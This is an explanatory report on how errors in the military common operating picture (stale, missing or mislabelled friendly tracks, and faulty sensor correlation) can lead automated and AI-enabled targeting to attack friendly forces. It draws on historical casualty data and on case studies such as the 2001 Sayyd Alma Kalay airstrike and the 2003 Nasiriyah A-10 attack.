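# Friendly fire in AI-enabled targeting caused by errors in the common operating picture

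## What the common operating picture is and how it can lead to friendly fire

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces, by people or systems, that was intended for the enemy. Soldiers also call it fratricide or, after the colour that stands for friendly units, "blue on blue". *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, begins its history of the subject in November 1758. Two detachments of the British Army in Pennsylvania, one under Colonel George Washington, apparently mistook each other for the French in fog at dusk, and between 13 and 40 men died.

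Armed forces now try to prevent such encounters by giving many units the same computed picture of where friendly, enemy and unknown objects are. Targeting software increasingly acts on this picture too. When a friendly unit is missing from the picture, in the wrong place or mislabelled, the software can recommend or carry out an attack on its own side.

Definitions of friendly fire vary, and the choice of definition affects how many cases are counted. The broadest covers anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, except their own weapon. It includes infantry hit by a faulty shell that falls short, but not a gun crew hurt when a faulty shell bursts in their gun. In the early 1990s, the US Army's training command used a much narrower definition, which covered only firing on friendly personnel or equipment in the belief that they were the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment used the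 broadest definition but excluded purely mechanical failures. It thought this made little difference, because few cases come from equipment failure alone.

*The Wrong Target* (Rasmussen, 2007), a thesis by a US Navy commander, distinguishes between friendly forces killed because the shooter targeted them and those killed because they were too close to a real enemy target. An error in the common operating picture can cause either. The shooter may target a friendly vehicle that is mislabelled as an enemy, or fire on an enemy without knowing that a friendly vehicle, missing from the picture, is beside it.

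### The shared picture and its tracks

The official US term is "common operational picture". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Operating Policy* (2024), define it as a "single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one Command". The display draws on a database. An earlier Joint Chiefs instruction, *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), describes it as a changing collection of objects that each user contributes to and filters to suit their area and role. Two headquarters with different filters can therefore see different units, even though the display is meant to be identical.

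Each entry in the database is a track, a continuously updated record of an object's estimated position, speed, identity label and track number. A track may represent a single aircraft or ship, or a group of troops and vehicles. When it represents a group, one symbol covers many things that a weapon could hit separately.

Tracks also differ in age. A 2008 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, since replaced by a 2020 edition, set a desired age limit of three minutes for a friendly aircraft's track and four hours for a friendly conventional land unit's. It told users to read positions in the oldest class of data as last reported and "in the general vicinity". A vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour can be 80 kilometres from its symbol after four hours. That may be tolerable at a theatre headquarters, which uses the picture to plan and follow a campaign. Units that fire weapons normally work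 from faster tactical displays. An old position becomes dangerous when it reaches a person or program that treats it as current.

Two kinds of targeting system use such pictures. An automated system classifies or engages objects by rules its engineers wrote, such as rules about how fast an object flies and how steeply it descends. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down allied aircraft in 2003, was automated in this sense. An AI-enabled targeting system uses machine-learned models, whose parameters come from training examples, to help detect, identify, rank or assign targets. This distinction is separate from how much control humans have, since an automated system may fire without anyone's approval and an AI-enabled one may only sort a list for an officer.

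### From position report to weapon release

The Office of Technology Assessment broke an attack into detection, classification, the decision to fire and the firing itself. A shared picture puts several more steps in front of the shooter. Take one friendly armoured vehicle near the front:

1. The vehicle reports its position. A satellite-navigation receiver works out where it is, and a radio sends the result to a blue force tracking system, which collects and displays the positions of friendly ground units. The report can fail to arrive, arrive late or carry a wrong position.
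2. Sensors detect the vehicle too. A drone's camera or a radar registers an object at that spot, with nothing to show whose it is. The sensor can misjudge where the object is or what type of vehicle it is.
3. Software joins the reports into a track. Correlation is the decision that two reports refer to the same object, and fusion combines them into one estimate. If correlation fails, the one vehicle becomes two tracks, a friendly one from its own report and an unidentified one from the sensor.
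4. The track gets an identity. Combat identification is the whole process of deciding whether an object is friendly, enemy or neutral before anyone fires, and it may include IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly transponder answers. A missing answer, or a rule that treats unknown objects as hostile, can turn the vehicle into an enemy.
5. Targeting software ranks the track as a target or excludes it. Exclusion works only on what the picture marks as friendly, so a vehicle with a wrong label or none can stay on the list.
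6. A person or a rule approves the attack. An officer who has only the same picture to check against can confirm its error.
7. The weapon leaves the launcher. It can still hit something other than the approved target, as in February 1991, when an anti-radar missile from a US F-4G aircraft failed to acquire its intended target, locked onto an American radar and wounded two soldiers.

An error early in this sequence need not lead to an attack. Investigators usually find that a chain of mistakes led to the misidentification, and that correcting any one of them would have prevented it. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 assessment, points out that makers of navigation equipment and makers of identification equipment could each claim to prevent 75 per cent of cases and both be right, because either kind of equipment could prevent many of the same cases. In one computer simulation of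 land combat, either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect identification was enough to eliminate friendly fire.

The argument depends on later checks having information that earlier ones lacked, which is less likely when they share a picture. If the ranking software, the approving officer and the final blocking rule all rely on the same track, one bad label gets past all of them, so the three checks work more like one. The network can also spread the label. In the system the Joint Chiefs of Staff described in 2008, each site could send its own correlation and fusion results to the others.

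### Absent, misplaced and mislabelled units

A common operating picture can be wrong about a friendly unit in three ways: it can have no track for the unit, a track in the wrong place, or a track in the right place with the wrong label. A missing track calls for a working report, a misplaced track for a fresher or more accurate position, and a mislabelled track for better evidence of identity. In use, though, one error can cause another. If the picture shows a unit five kilometres south of its true position, it shows no friendly unit where the unit actually is, so a vehicle that a sensor detects there appears to be unknown.

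A unit can be missing from the picture through no fault of its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count it as an outage when tracks are lost on the way up to the theatre picture, or when delays increase enough to compromise the picture. They require critical sites to be available 99.8 per cent of the year, which allows about seventeen and a half hours of unplanned outage.

The Office of Technology Assessment recounts a near miss from the 1991 Gulf War in which US tank crews almost fired on American scouts because they had the wrong position for the scouts' unit. The tanks were waiting for that unit to catch up and had confirmed by radio that all its forces were behind them. Two Iraqi T-55 tanks crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Everything the crews knew about positions indicated that these were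 Iraqi too. Then one gunner noticed in his thermal sight the hot wheels characteristic of US infantry fighting vehicles and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were the scouts, who had been reported behind the tanks and heading north but were actually ahead of them and heading west. The gunner caught the error because his thermal sight gave him evidence that didn't depend on the crews' shared picture of unit positions.

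A wrong label caused another friendly fire incident in the same war. Two US units were driving in parallel at night with a low rise between them when Iraqi infantry fired rocket-propelled grenades at American fighting vehicles on one side. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for muzzle flashes from Iraqi tanks, fired back and hit some of those fighting vehicles.

The best evidence in the 1993 assessment on which of these errors matters most comes from mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in California, where weapons fire coded laser pulses and instruments record who hit whom. A RAND analyst went through 83 battalion-sized battles and examined 18 cases of friendly fire. Knowing where friendly forces were would have prevented about five in six of these cases. In half of the cases, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring friendly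 unit was. In another third, he needed the position of a single isolated vehicle, which is harder to supply. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were so close together that only an identification device would have helped.

Eighteen cases from one stretch of desert are weak evidence. Preliminary data from a similar range at Hohenfels in Germany, which is smaller and has hills for landmarks, suggested that misidentification mattered more there than disorientation. Data from real combat are closer to the Californian result. According to US Army figures, failures of coordination caused 45 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and misidentification of the target caused 26 per cent. All these data predate routine satellite navigation in vehicles, which has presumably prevented many of the cases where crews were simply lost. It has also made forces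 more dependent on the position reports that replaced the map and compass.

### How common friendly fire is

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 35 of the 148 American combat deaths (24 per cent) and 72 of the 467 wounded (15 per cent). Of those it killed, 28 were in vehicles. The figures came as a shock because the usual estimate was much lower. Shrader's *Amicicide* (1982), a large collection of historical incidents, put friendly fire at under 2 per cent of casualties, and Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* describes this as the generally accepted rate.

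The low estimate has not held up well. Casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and in Vietnam such cases went into the files as "accidental self-destruction" or "misadventure". Where somebody examined the wounds, the share came out far higher. The Office of Technology Assessment collected the surveys that did this. The figures below follow the Army's narrow definition, except those for the Gulf War, which are the original counts and include some deaths from faulty missiles and shells that the narrow definition would class as accidents:

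| Survey | Friendly fire, share of deaths | Friendly fire, share of wounded |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, 1944, autopsied dead only | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–68, 500 autopsies | 10% | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 (original count) | 24% | 15% |

The Vietnam figure is probably a minimum, because it counts only wounds from four types of weapon that were almost certainly in US or allied hands. The assessment concludes from such data that 15 to 20 per cent "may be the norm", which goes somewhat further than the surveys support. The surveys cover a few units, and the Second World War ones come from jungle fighting against one enemy. They are strong evidence that 2 per cent is too low, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

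In the Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the military historian Christopher Lawrence also says that the 2 per cent figure is probably low and that he knows of no definitive study since the Second World War. His correspondent Dermot Rooney cites a wartime Canadian study of fragments taken from the wounded, which attributed 7 to 21 per cent of Allied casualties in one 1945 operation to Allied artillery alone.

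Part of the rise in recorded friendly fire in 1991 came from better detection. American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which leave an unmistakable trace, and no other force on that battlefield had them. Such evidence had been rare before then. One exception came in 1942, after night actions off Guadalcanal, when the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen shell holes stained with green dye, the colour that the US cruiser *San Francisco* used to mark its shots.

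The rest of the dispute is about the denominator. The usual rate is a force's friendly-fire deaths (F) divided by all its combat deaths (F + E, where E is the number killed by the enemy). In 1991 F was 35 and E was 113, which gives 24 per cent. Had Iraqi forces killed 1,715 Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have given a rate of 2 per cent. A high rate can therefore result from careless shooting or an ineffective enemy, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

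Some officers prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with the losses a force inflicts. The 35 friendly-fire deaths equal less than 1 per cent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison appropriate for a war between equals, where relative attrition helps to decide who wins. It thought the share of a force's own casualties was the appropriate measure when the outcome is hardly in doubt and the open question is how many lives will be lost.

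The same arithmetic may explain why two accounts of the wars after 2001 seem to conflict. Rasmussen holds that friendly-fire rates in Afghanistan and Iraq were high compared with the Second World War, although absolute numbers had fallen steeply. StrategyPage (2010), a military news site and a weaker source, reports 30 deaths in 55 US Army friendly-fire incidents since September 2001, about 1 per cent of combat deaths. A long insurgency adds many deaths from enemy action, which lowers friendly fire's share of the total even if troops are no more careful.

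Neither denominator is much use for judging targeting software. A better measure would be how often friendly units come under attack per engagement, or per hour they spend within reach of the system. The training-centre data allow a similar measure for artillery. In those data, 3.6 per cent of fire missions hit friendly forces, but only about a third of missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something hit friendly forces. Casualty totals from past wars cannot yield such a rate because they leave out the occasions when the system worked.

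Most public evidence on automated and computer-assisted air defence comes from investigations of single incidents, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*'s shootdown of a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in 2024. Investigators can trace a wrong label in these systems to a particular rule, setting or broken link. To attribute an attack to a machine-learned model, they would need the sensor data and the model's output from that moment, and they would have to show that a correct output would have stopped the attack. The older cases are therefore only indirect evidence about AI-enabled systems. Both kinds of system follow largely the same steps from receiving a report to firing a weapon, so the same gaps in position and identity data can mislead both. But a machine-learned model labels objects based on training examples, so its errors may not come from any rule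 an engineer wrote.

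## Friendly positions that are missing, late or wrong

Most ground units appear as friendly on a shared picture only because they report their own positions. The label therefore depends on equipment the unit carries and on a working connection from that equipment to everyone else's screen.

### From receiver to display

A blue force tracking transmitter uses a satellite link or ground radio to send the unit's identity and the position from the vehicle's satellite-navigation receiver. In the US Army's first widely used system, each report passed through several satellite hops and a network operations centre before it reached other vehicles. The second generation sends the report through a ground station and straight back up to a satellite. DefenceTalk, a military news site, expected this version in the field from the end of 2011.

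Aircraft, ships and some ground units instead report over Link 16, the tactical radio network that US and many allied forces share. It divides time into slots and groups them by function. *Link-16 Data Exchange* gives the US Navy's list of these groups, one of which carries the precise participant location and identification message (PPLI), in which a user reports its own position and identity. How often a user needs to send a PPLI depends partly on how fast and how far it moves, according to Shephard Media's *Link 16 Breaks New Ground*, a vendor-sponsored white paper.

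Gateways connect these networks. A tank's satellite report reaches a fighter's Link 16 display only if a gateway converts it, and if the gateway fails, every unit that reports through it disappears from the other network's picture at once. A gateway can also make an old position look current by marking the report with the time it was forwarded instead of the time of the original position fix.

Published refresh intervals for friendly positions range from seconds to minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* (2004) reports that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers saw their own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly units took several minutes. A crew that saw its own icon update quickly could easily have assumed that the others did too. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012), the satellite delay was often as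 long as five minutes until a software update cut it to ten seconds or less. The delay mattered more for aircraft. In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), the product director for the aviation version of Blue Force Tracking said that the system gave a "snapshot" that had been good enough for five years but did not meet the stated requirement.

Faster updates can still be wrong. In spring 2014, a US Army brigade and a Marine battalion tested new software for the successor system, Joint Battle Command-Platform, in Texas and New Mexico. *Joint Battle Command* (2015), by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that they saw "ghost" icons for friendly forces that were not there, icons that moved across the map at up to 200 kilometres an hour (some of them for parked vehicles), and map grid lines as much as 1,500 metres out of place.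 After the programme tried to fix the racing icons, soldiers at a later exercise saw icons that lagged 30 minutes to an hour behind the units.

DOT&E judged this version not operationally effective, although it had passed the previous one in 2013, so the upgrade had made the picture worse. DOT&E recorded that the Army later tested its corrections. This 2014 version shows that a friendly position can go wrong after the receiver has calculated it correctly, but it is no guide to today's error rates. The soldiers also said the ghost icons made them trust the system less, and a crew that stops trusting its display goes back to the voice radio.

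### Units that carry no transmitter

A Pentagon analysis of training and combat in the 1990s, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that ground forces were the victims in about 97 per cent of friendly-fire cases. They are also the hardest to equip, because there are so many of them. The general who commanded the US Army's V Corps in 2003 called blue force tracking extraordinarily successful but said that its fielding was "thin". There had been too little time to build more sets, and the satellites could not have carried the extra traffic. American forces in Iraq used as many as nine tracking systems, which often could not exchange data.

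Coverage has since grown a great deal. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017) reports that the Army and Marine Corps had about 55,000 tracking devices in 2010, and the U.S. Army's *Army Mission Command Systems* gives a figure of more than 120,000 platforms for the older system and its upgrades. These platforms are usually vehicles, however, and infantry also operate on foot. Joint Battle Command-Platform shows soldiers on foot if they carry Nett Warrior, a networked device for dismounted troops. Without it, a squad's only icon may be that of the carrier it left.

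Local militias fighting beside a regular army may have no transmitter, and allies may report on a network that the shooter's display does not receive. MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024) reprints US Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski's warning to forces without Link 16 that American commanders would regard them as a "blue-on-blue engagement generator". Rasmussen wrote in 2007 that no universal system for identifying friendly forces existed. Friendly units may therefore be present in an area where the display shows none.

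### How far a unit moves from its icon

A late report misplaces a moving unit by a distance that is easy to calculate:

displacement = speed × age of report

A vehicle driving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) is 900 metres from its icon when the position report is 60 seconds old. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is 3,000 metres from its icon after 12 seconds. The report ages below are examples, except for five minutes, which is the upper figure for early satellite tracking.

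| Age of report | Vehicle, 15 m/s | Helicopter, 60 m/s | Jet, 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 180 m | 720 m | 3 km |
| 60 seconds | 900 m | 3.6 km | 15 km |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 18 km | 75 km |

An icon's age is the time its report spent in transit plus the time since it arrived. If a vehicle reports once a minute and each report takes 30 seconds to get through, its icon is 30 seconds old when a report arrives and 90 seconds old just before the next one. At 15 metres per second, the position error ranges from 450 to 1,350 metres. For comparison, military officials in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* say troops should be at least a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) from a 2,000-pound bomb, a distance the same vehicle covers in 27 seconds.

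The formula gives the distance for a unit that travels in a straight line; a unit on a winding road ends up closer to its icon. Software can move the icon forward along the last reported course. This removes most of the error while the unit keeps going the same way, but it increases the largest possible error. If the aircraft in the example turned back immediately after its report, it could be almost 3 kilometres behind the reported point while its icon was 3 kilometres ahead of that point, an error of nearly 6 kilometres. A blocking rule can allow for this by enlarging the protected zone around a unit as its report ages, provided that the age is correct.

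### Jamming, false signals, silence and terrain

A jammer that drowns out navigation signals stops a vehicle's receiver from calculating its position. Some vehicles can then estimate their movement from other instruments for a while. Otherwise, new positions stop coming, and the vehicle's icon stays where it was or disappears. Jamming the communications link looks much the same on the screen, but the crew still know where they are. In both cases the last report gets older, so a display that shows the report's age gives some warning.

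Spoofing, the use of false navigation signals, is harder to notice. The receiver calculates a wrong position and the transmitter sends it out on time, under the right identity. The formula gives an error close to zero because the report is recent, while the true error may be several kilometres. Agreement between neighbouring vehicles is weak evidence that their positions are right, since the same false signal may have misled them all. Only evidence that does not depend on satellite navigation, such as a landmark or a radar fix, can expose the error reliably. A speed check catches false positions that move implausibly fast, but not those that move at normal speed. DOT&E noted that tactical ground forces should not normally exceed 70 kilometres an hour, so an icon moving at 200 is clearly wrong.

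A reconnaissance team may prefer not to transmit its position, even though this hides it from friendly forces, because the enemy can detect the signal. Positions can also go missing when units lose their connection to the network. StrategyPage reports that hills and mountains in Afghanistan disrupted the satellite link. The Marines' own tracking network in 2003 relied on line-of-sight relay towers, and fast-moving units often moved out of their range.

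Explaining how hostile interference could lead to friendly fire is much easier than establishing how often it does. Jamming played no part in two of the best-known attacks on friendly troops whose location was mistaken.

### The airstrike at Sayyd Alma Kalay, 2001

On the morning of 5 December 2001, a US Air Force B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hilltop at Sayyd Alma Kalay, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan. American special forces were there with fighters led by Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader later that day. Karzai was in a nearby schoolhouse, and flying glass cut his face.

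The fullest contemporary account, the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, places the events at the neighbouring village of Showali Kowt. Two days of fighting had pushed the Taliban back across a river, and a second special forces team had just arrived. One of its commanders called for airstrikes on the Taliban still in the ridges on the far side. An Air Force controller on the ground worked out the enemy's position with a handheld GPS receiver, then changed its batteries. The receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and he radioed those coordinates to the bomber without re-entering the target.

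StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that a few minutes earlier the controller had calculated a target position for Navy F-18s in degrees, minutes and seconds. The B-52 needed decimal fractions of a degree, so he calculated it again, and then the battery ran low. He had already worked with correct target coordinates twice, so he had little reason to suspect the next set.

The battery explanation is plausible but thinly sourced. It comes from defence officials who spoke anonymously while the military inquiry was still open, and the Pentagon declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times. Later retellings, such as Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, state it as fact, but they probably repeat the same account and so add no independent support. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the controller's survival. Such a bomb should land within 13 metres of its coordinates, yet the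 newspaper found no record that he was wounded. He may have taken the reading elsewhere on the hill, or walked away before the bomb fell.

The number of dead is uncertain too. *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001), written for the Pentagon's press service on the day of the strike, reported three Americans killed and 19 injured. The Pentagon put the Afghan dead at six. Karzai's brother and a bodyguard later put them at about 25, and a US Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge that figure.

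If the account is right, the receiver worked as designed. It gave an accurate position for a friendly unit, which the controller passed on as the enemy's. Coordinates alone do not show whether they mark friendly or enemy forces. Comparing them with known friendly positions would have exposed the mistake, but even in 2004 most pilots learned where friendly troops were by voice radio, from the ground or from a command aircraft. That summer the US Air Force planned to test a cockpit display of blue force tracking data that would let a pilot check a target area for friendly troops before attacking. Such a display would have helped on the hilltop only if someone there had been transmitting their position.

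As more weapons fly to coordinates, targeting depends more on whoever supplies those coordinates. Rasmussen saw this as a growing risk and opened his thesis with a case from December 2006. An experienced F/A-18 pilot in Helmand, Afghanistan, had precise GPS coordinates from a ground controller, followed procedure and was cleared to fire. He hit a trench held by British Royal Marines and killed one of them.

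### The A-10 attack at Nasiriyah, 2003

At Nasiriyah nobody confused two sets of coordinates. The air controller was wrong about which company was in front.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Marine battalion had orders to seize two bridges on the eastern side of Nasiriyah, one over the Euphrates in the south and one over the Saddam Canal in the north. Four kilometres of built-up road ran between them. According to *An-Nasiriyah*, an official history from Marine Corps University, Company B crossed the southern bridge first and turned east to bypass the road. Its vehicles broke through a thin crust of earth and sank into silt and sewage. Buildings, power lines and crowded radio channels then cut most communications for the company and for the battalion commander, who was travelling with it.

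Company C was supposed to follow Company B. Its commander crossed the bridge, saw no sign of Company B and concluded that it had driven straight on to the canal. He took his own company up the road under heavy fire and across the northern bridge. At about one o'clock he managed to tell the battalion commander by radio that he had secured the bridge. Then the radio failed again. The only others who heard the message were beside the battalion commander, and they had little or no radio contact with Company B.

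Company B's forward air controller, the officer who directed its air support, therefore still believed that his company was the foremost American unit and that everyone north of the canal was Iraqi. Company C had no air controller. With heavy fire coming from across the canal, Company B's controller called on the emergency frequency for any available aircraft, and two Air National Guard A-10s answered. The pilots reported vehicles north of the bridge. The controller, who could see neither the aircraft nor the targets, asked his company's commander whether the company was still in the lead, and the commander said yes. The controller and the pilots used the smoke of a burning vehicle as their reference point, without knowing that the vehicle was Company C's.

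He cleared the A-10s to attack anything north of the canal. Under a standing order, he needed the battalion commander's agreement to approve an attack without seeing the aircraft or the target, but he doubted he could reach the commander in time. He later explained, "I felt that if I did not act, Marines would die."

The attacks lasted about 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details 'Friendly Fire' Casualties in Deadly Battle*. The Marines mistook the first bombs for Iraqi mortar fire and recognised the aircraft only when they fired their 30-millimetre guns. A lieutenant fired two red star clusters, the signal to cease fire, which the pilots may have mistaken for tracer fire. Anti-aircraft fire kept the A-10s high, and higher command had ruled out flags and orange recognition panels on the vehicles. When four amphibious vehicles drove south with the wounded, the pilots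 mistook them for an Iraqi armoured column that intelligence had warned of. The controller approved that attack as well, and missiles hit two of the vehicles.

At one point he thought he saw American Humvees ahead of him and told the pilots to stop. He asked Company B's commander again, got the same answer and let the pilots continue. The attack ended after a platoon commander in Company C found a radio with a long antenna and reached the battalion's fire support coordinator.

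Eighteen Marines died that day. US Central Command's investigation, released a year later, attributed eight deaths to enemy fire and could not determine the cause of the other ten. Official counts of the wounded differ. The U.S. Air Force's summary, *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), says that one of 17 wounded Marines was conclusively hit by friendly fire, while an addendum to the investigation, quoted in the Marine history, says that 15 were wounded by a mixture of friendly and enemy fire. At least eight Marines testified that they had seen comrades hit when the aircraft struck, and Salon (2004) criticised the inquiry for contradicting nearly every eyewitness. Film from the A-10s' gun cameras might have settled some of this, but the Associated Press reported in *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* (2004) that nobody had preserved it.

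The investigators cleared the pilots and named the controller's breach of the standing order as the direct cause. This was correct as far as it went, because if he had obeyed the order, he would have either reached someone who knew where Company C was or held fire. But he did check twice with the officer next to him, who had missed the same radio message and so had no new information to give him.

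US Army researchers Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) attribute the attack more broadly to a breakdown in shared understanding and to reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings. A better briefing would have helped little, because the plan it described failed when Company B's vehicles sank.

Even slow tracking might have been enough. Another company later drove the same road at about 43 miles an hour, a speed that covers the four kilometres in three and a half minutes. Company C had been fighting north of the canal for longer than that when the A-10s arrived, so a display running five minutes late would already have shown it across the bridge. This assumes that its vehicles were transmitting and that the controller or the pilots had a screen that showed them.

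## How sensor reports are joined into tracks, and how the joining fails

A friendly vehicle's own position report and a drone's sighting of it become one track only if correlation software matches them to the same object. The software does this mainly by measuring how far apart the two reports are.

### The correlation test

Tracking software repeats the same steps each time new sensor data arrive. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) sets them out for a civilian system that follows road vehicles with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses:

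1. Predict. The software moves every existing track forward to the time of the new measurement, on the assumption that the vehicle has kept its speed and rate of turn.
2. Compare. It works out how far each measurement lies from each predicted position, allowing for the uncertainty of both.
3. Accept or reject. It discards pairs that are further apart than a set limit, called the gate. It then matches the closest remaining pairs first and uses each measurement and each track only once.
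4. Update. A matched measurement corrects its track. An unmatched one starts a new tentative track, which the software confirms after enough further matches. A track that finds no match collects a missed observation.

The comparison usually relies on the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also serves to compare two tracks from different sensors:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimated positions, each a column giving metres east and metres north. P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices, which hold the expected squared error on each axis and how much the errors on the two axes vary together. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, which here takes the place of division. The result, d², is the squared gap between the estimates relative to the expected error. If the errors on the two axes are unrelated, the formula simplifies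 to squaring the gap on each axis, dividing it by the sum of the two estimates' expected squared errors on that axis, and adding the results.

If both estimates describe the same object, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each axis, and is below 9.21 in 99 per cent of cases. *ModTrack* (2026), a system that combines detections from several sensors, uses 9.21 as its gate.

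Even a perfectly calibrated system therefore rejects 1 per cent of true pairs. With one comparison every 12 seconds, that is three wrong rejections an hour for each object. A confirmation rule keeps most of these from becoming lasting tracks by requiring further reports that match the stray one, but it also means that real new objects take longer to appear.

### One friendly aircraft, two tracks

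Suppose two radars see the same friendly aircraft, each with a typical random error (standard deviation) of 100 metres on each axis. One radar is misaligned and places everything 600 metres too far east. Leaving random error aside, the gap between the two estimates is 600 metres on one axis and zero on the other, so:

d² = 600² ÷ (100² + 100²) = 360,000 ÷ 20,000 = 18

This is well above 9.21, so the software registers a second aircraft and creates a new track for it. The friendly label, which came from an IFF reply matched to the first track, stays on that track. To an operator, the duplicate looks like an unidentified aircraft flying in formation with a friendly one.

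With these errors, a misalignment of more than about 430 metres puts the pair over the limit. Random error sometimes cancels part of a larger offset, and in the 600-metre case the pair would still pass about 9 per cent of the time, so the duplicate might disappear and reappear. Comparing longer stretches of track doesn't help much. *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors* (2021) matches the positions that cars broadcast for themselves to cars in a camera's view, and averages the distance over several past time steps. Averaging reduces the effect of random error but not of a constant misalignment, so it strengthens the false evidence that there are two objects.

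Small faults can cause a misalignment of 600 metres. A radar whose bearings are off by half a degree will misplace an aircraft 70 kilometres away by about 610 metres. A clock error of 2.4 seconds will misplace an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second by 600 metres. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, lists clock differences, uncertainty about a radar's own location and orientation, and measurement bias as causes of such "registration errors", and warns that these errors can produce several ghost tracks for one target.

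Engineers correct registration errors by comparing what several sensors report about the same objects. *On Universal Sensor Registration* (2018) points out that two sensors allow only relative correction, while three or more can, in practice, reveal each sensor's absolute error. Relative correction can make two radars agree and remove the duplicate track, but both radars may still be wrong. The remaining track may then be hundreds of metres from the aircraft, and so from any position the aircraft reports for itself.

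Late position reports can also split a track. If a vehicle has driven 900 metres since its last report, d² is 40.5 with the same 100-metre errors, so a drone's fresh detection of the vehicle becomes a separate, unlabelled object. Software can allow for this by increasing the stated error of a position as it ages, but the larger error makes wrong matches more likely.

### Merged tracks and swapped labels

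If the gap is still 600 metres but the stated error of both estimates rises to 300 metres per axis, d² falls to 2. That is well inside the gate, so the software treats the estimates as one object. If they came from a friendly vehicle and an enemy one, the picture has a single symbol halfway between them. Labelling that symbol friendly would protect the enemy. If it is labelled hostile, the friendly vehicle is missing from the picture and is 300 metres from a target.

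Narrowing the gate to prevent mergers produces duplicate tracks, so no setting avoids both errors. The right compromise depends on how closely friendly and enemy units are mixed.

Chains of matches can also merge objects that would fail a direct comparison. With 100-metre errors, reports at 0, 400 and 800 metres along a road each match their neighbour, although the first and last are too far apart to match each other. *ModTrack* adds a fixed maximum distance to stop such chains. It also splits any group that contains two reports from the same sensor, assuming that a sensor does not report the same object twice.

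*A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) and *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) both describe another weakness of the distance formula. Because the formula divides by uncertainty, an imprecise report can score as closer than a precise one that is nearer. Suppose a friendly track has a predicted error of 100 metres per axis. A precise sensor, with an error of 50 metres, reports an object 300 metres from the track's predicted position, which gives a d² of 7.2. A poor sensor, with an error of 300 metres, reports another object 600 metres from that position, which gives 3.6. The software therefore matches the poor sensor's report to the track. If the precise report came from the friendly vehicle, the software starts a new track for that vehicle, with no friendly label.

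The remedy in both papers is the association log-likelihood distance, which adds a term that grows with the combined uncertainty. In this example, the scores become about 26.1 for the precise report and 26.6 for the poor one, so the nearer object narrowly wins.

Two vehicles can swap labels even when every track is matched to a sensor report. For example, a friendly vehicle drives south-east towards a junction while an unidentified one drives north-east towards it. They arrive together and both turn, the friendly vehicle to the north-east and the other to the south-east. Software that predicts straight-line movement then gives the friendly label to the vehicle heading south-east, and the real friendly vehicle is tracked as unidentified.

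Such a swap is hard to notice because the picture still shows one friendly and one unidentified vehicle, each with a smooth track and no missed observations. The friendly vehicle's next position report would expose the mistake, provided that the vehicle sends one and the software rechecks matches it has already made.

Machine-learned trackers try to reduce swaps by using objects' appearance as well as their expected positions. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) describes a tracker that combines features from several cameras and lidar in an overhead view. It needs no explicit model of motion, so it relies less on the assumption that misled the software at the junction. The paper reports that the tracker significantly reduces identity switches, the research term for a track that jumps to another object. On nuScenes, a public collection of city-driving recordings, its average tracking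 accuracy was 74.7.

That accuracy figure is a poor measure of friendly-fire risk because it combines missed objects, false alarms and identity switches. A switch is usually counted as one error, when it happens, however long the wrong label persists. Suppose a system follows one friendly and one enemy vehicle through 100 video frames without a miss, but swaps their identities halfway through. It makes two errors in 200 observations and scores 99 per cent, yet half of its friend-or-enemy labels are wrong.

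Appearance-based tracking is also easier in city driving than on a battlefield. In a city, cars differ in colour and shape, the sensors are close, and drivers do not disguise their cars as others. Two vehicles of the same type, seen from a drone through dust, are much harder to tell apart. Learning has not replaced the older test everywhere. *ModTrack* still groups its detections with the chi-square gate, which lets an investigator recalculate d² and see why the software joined two reports.

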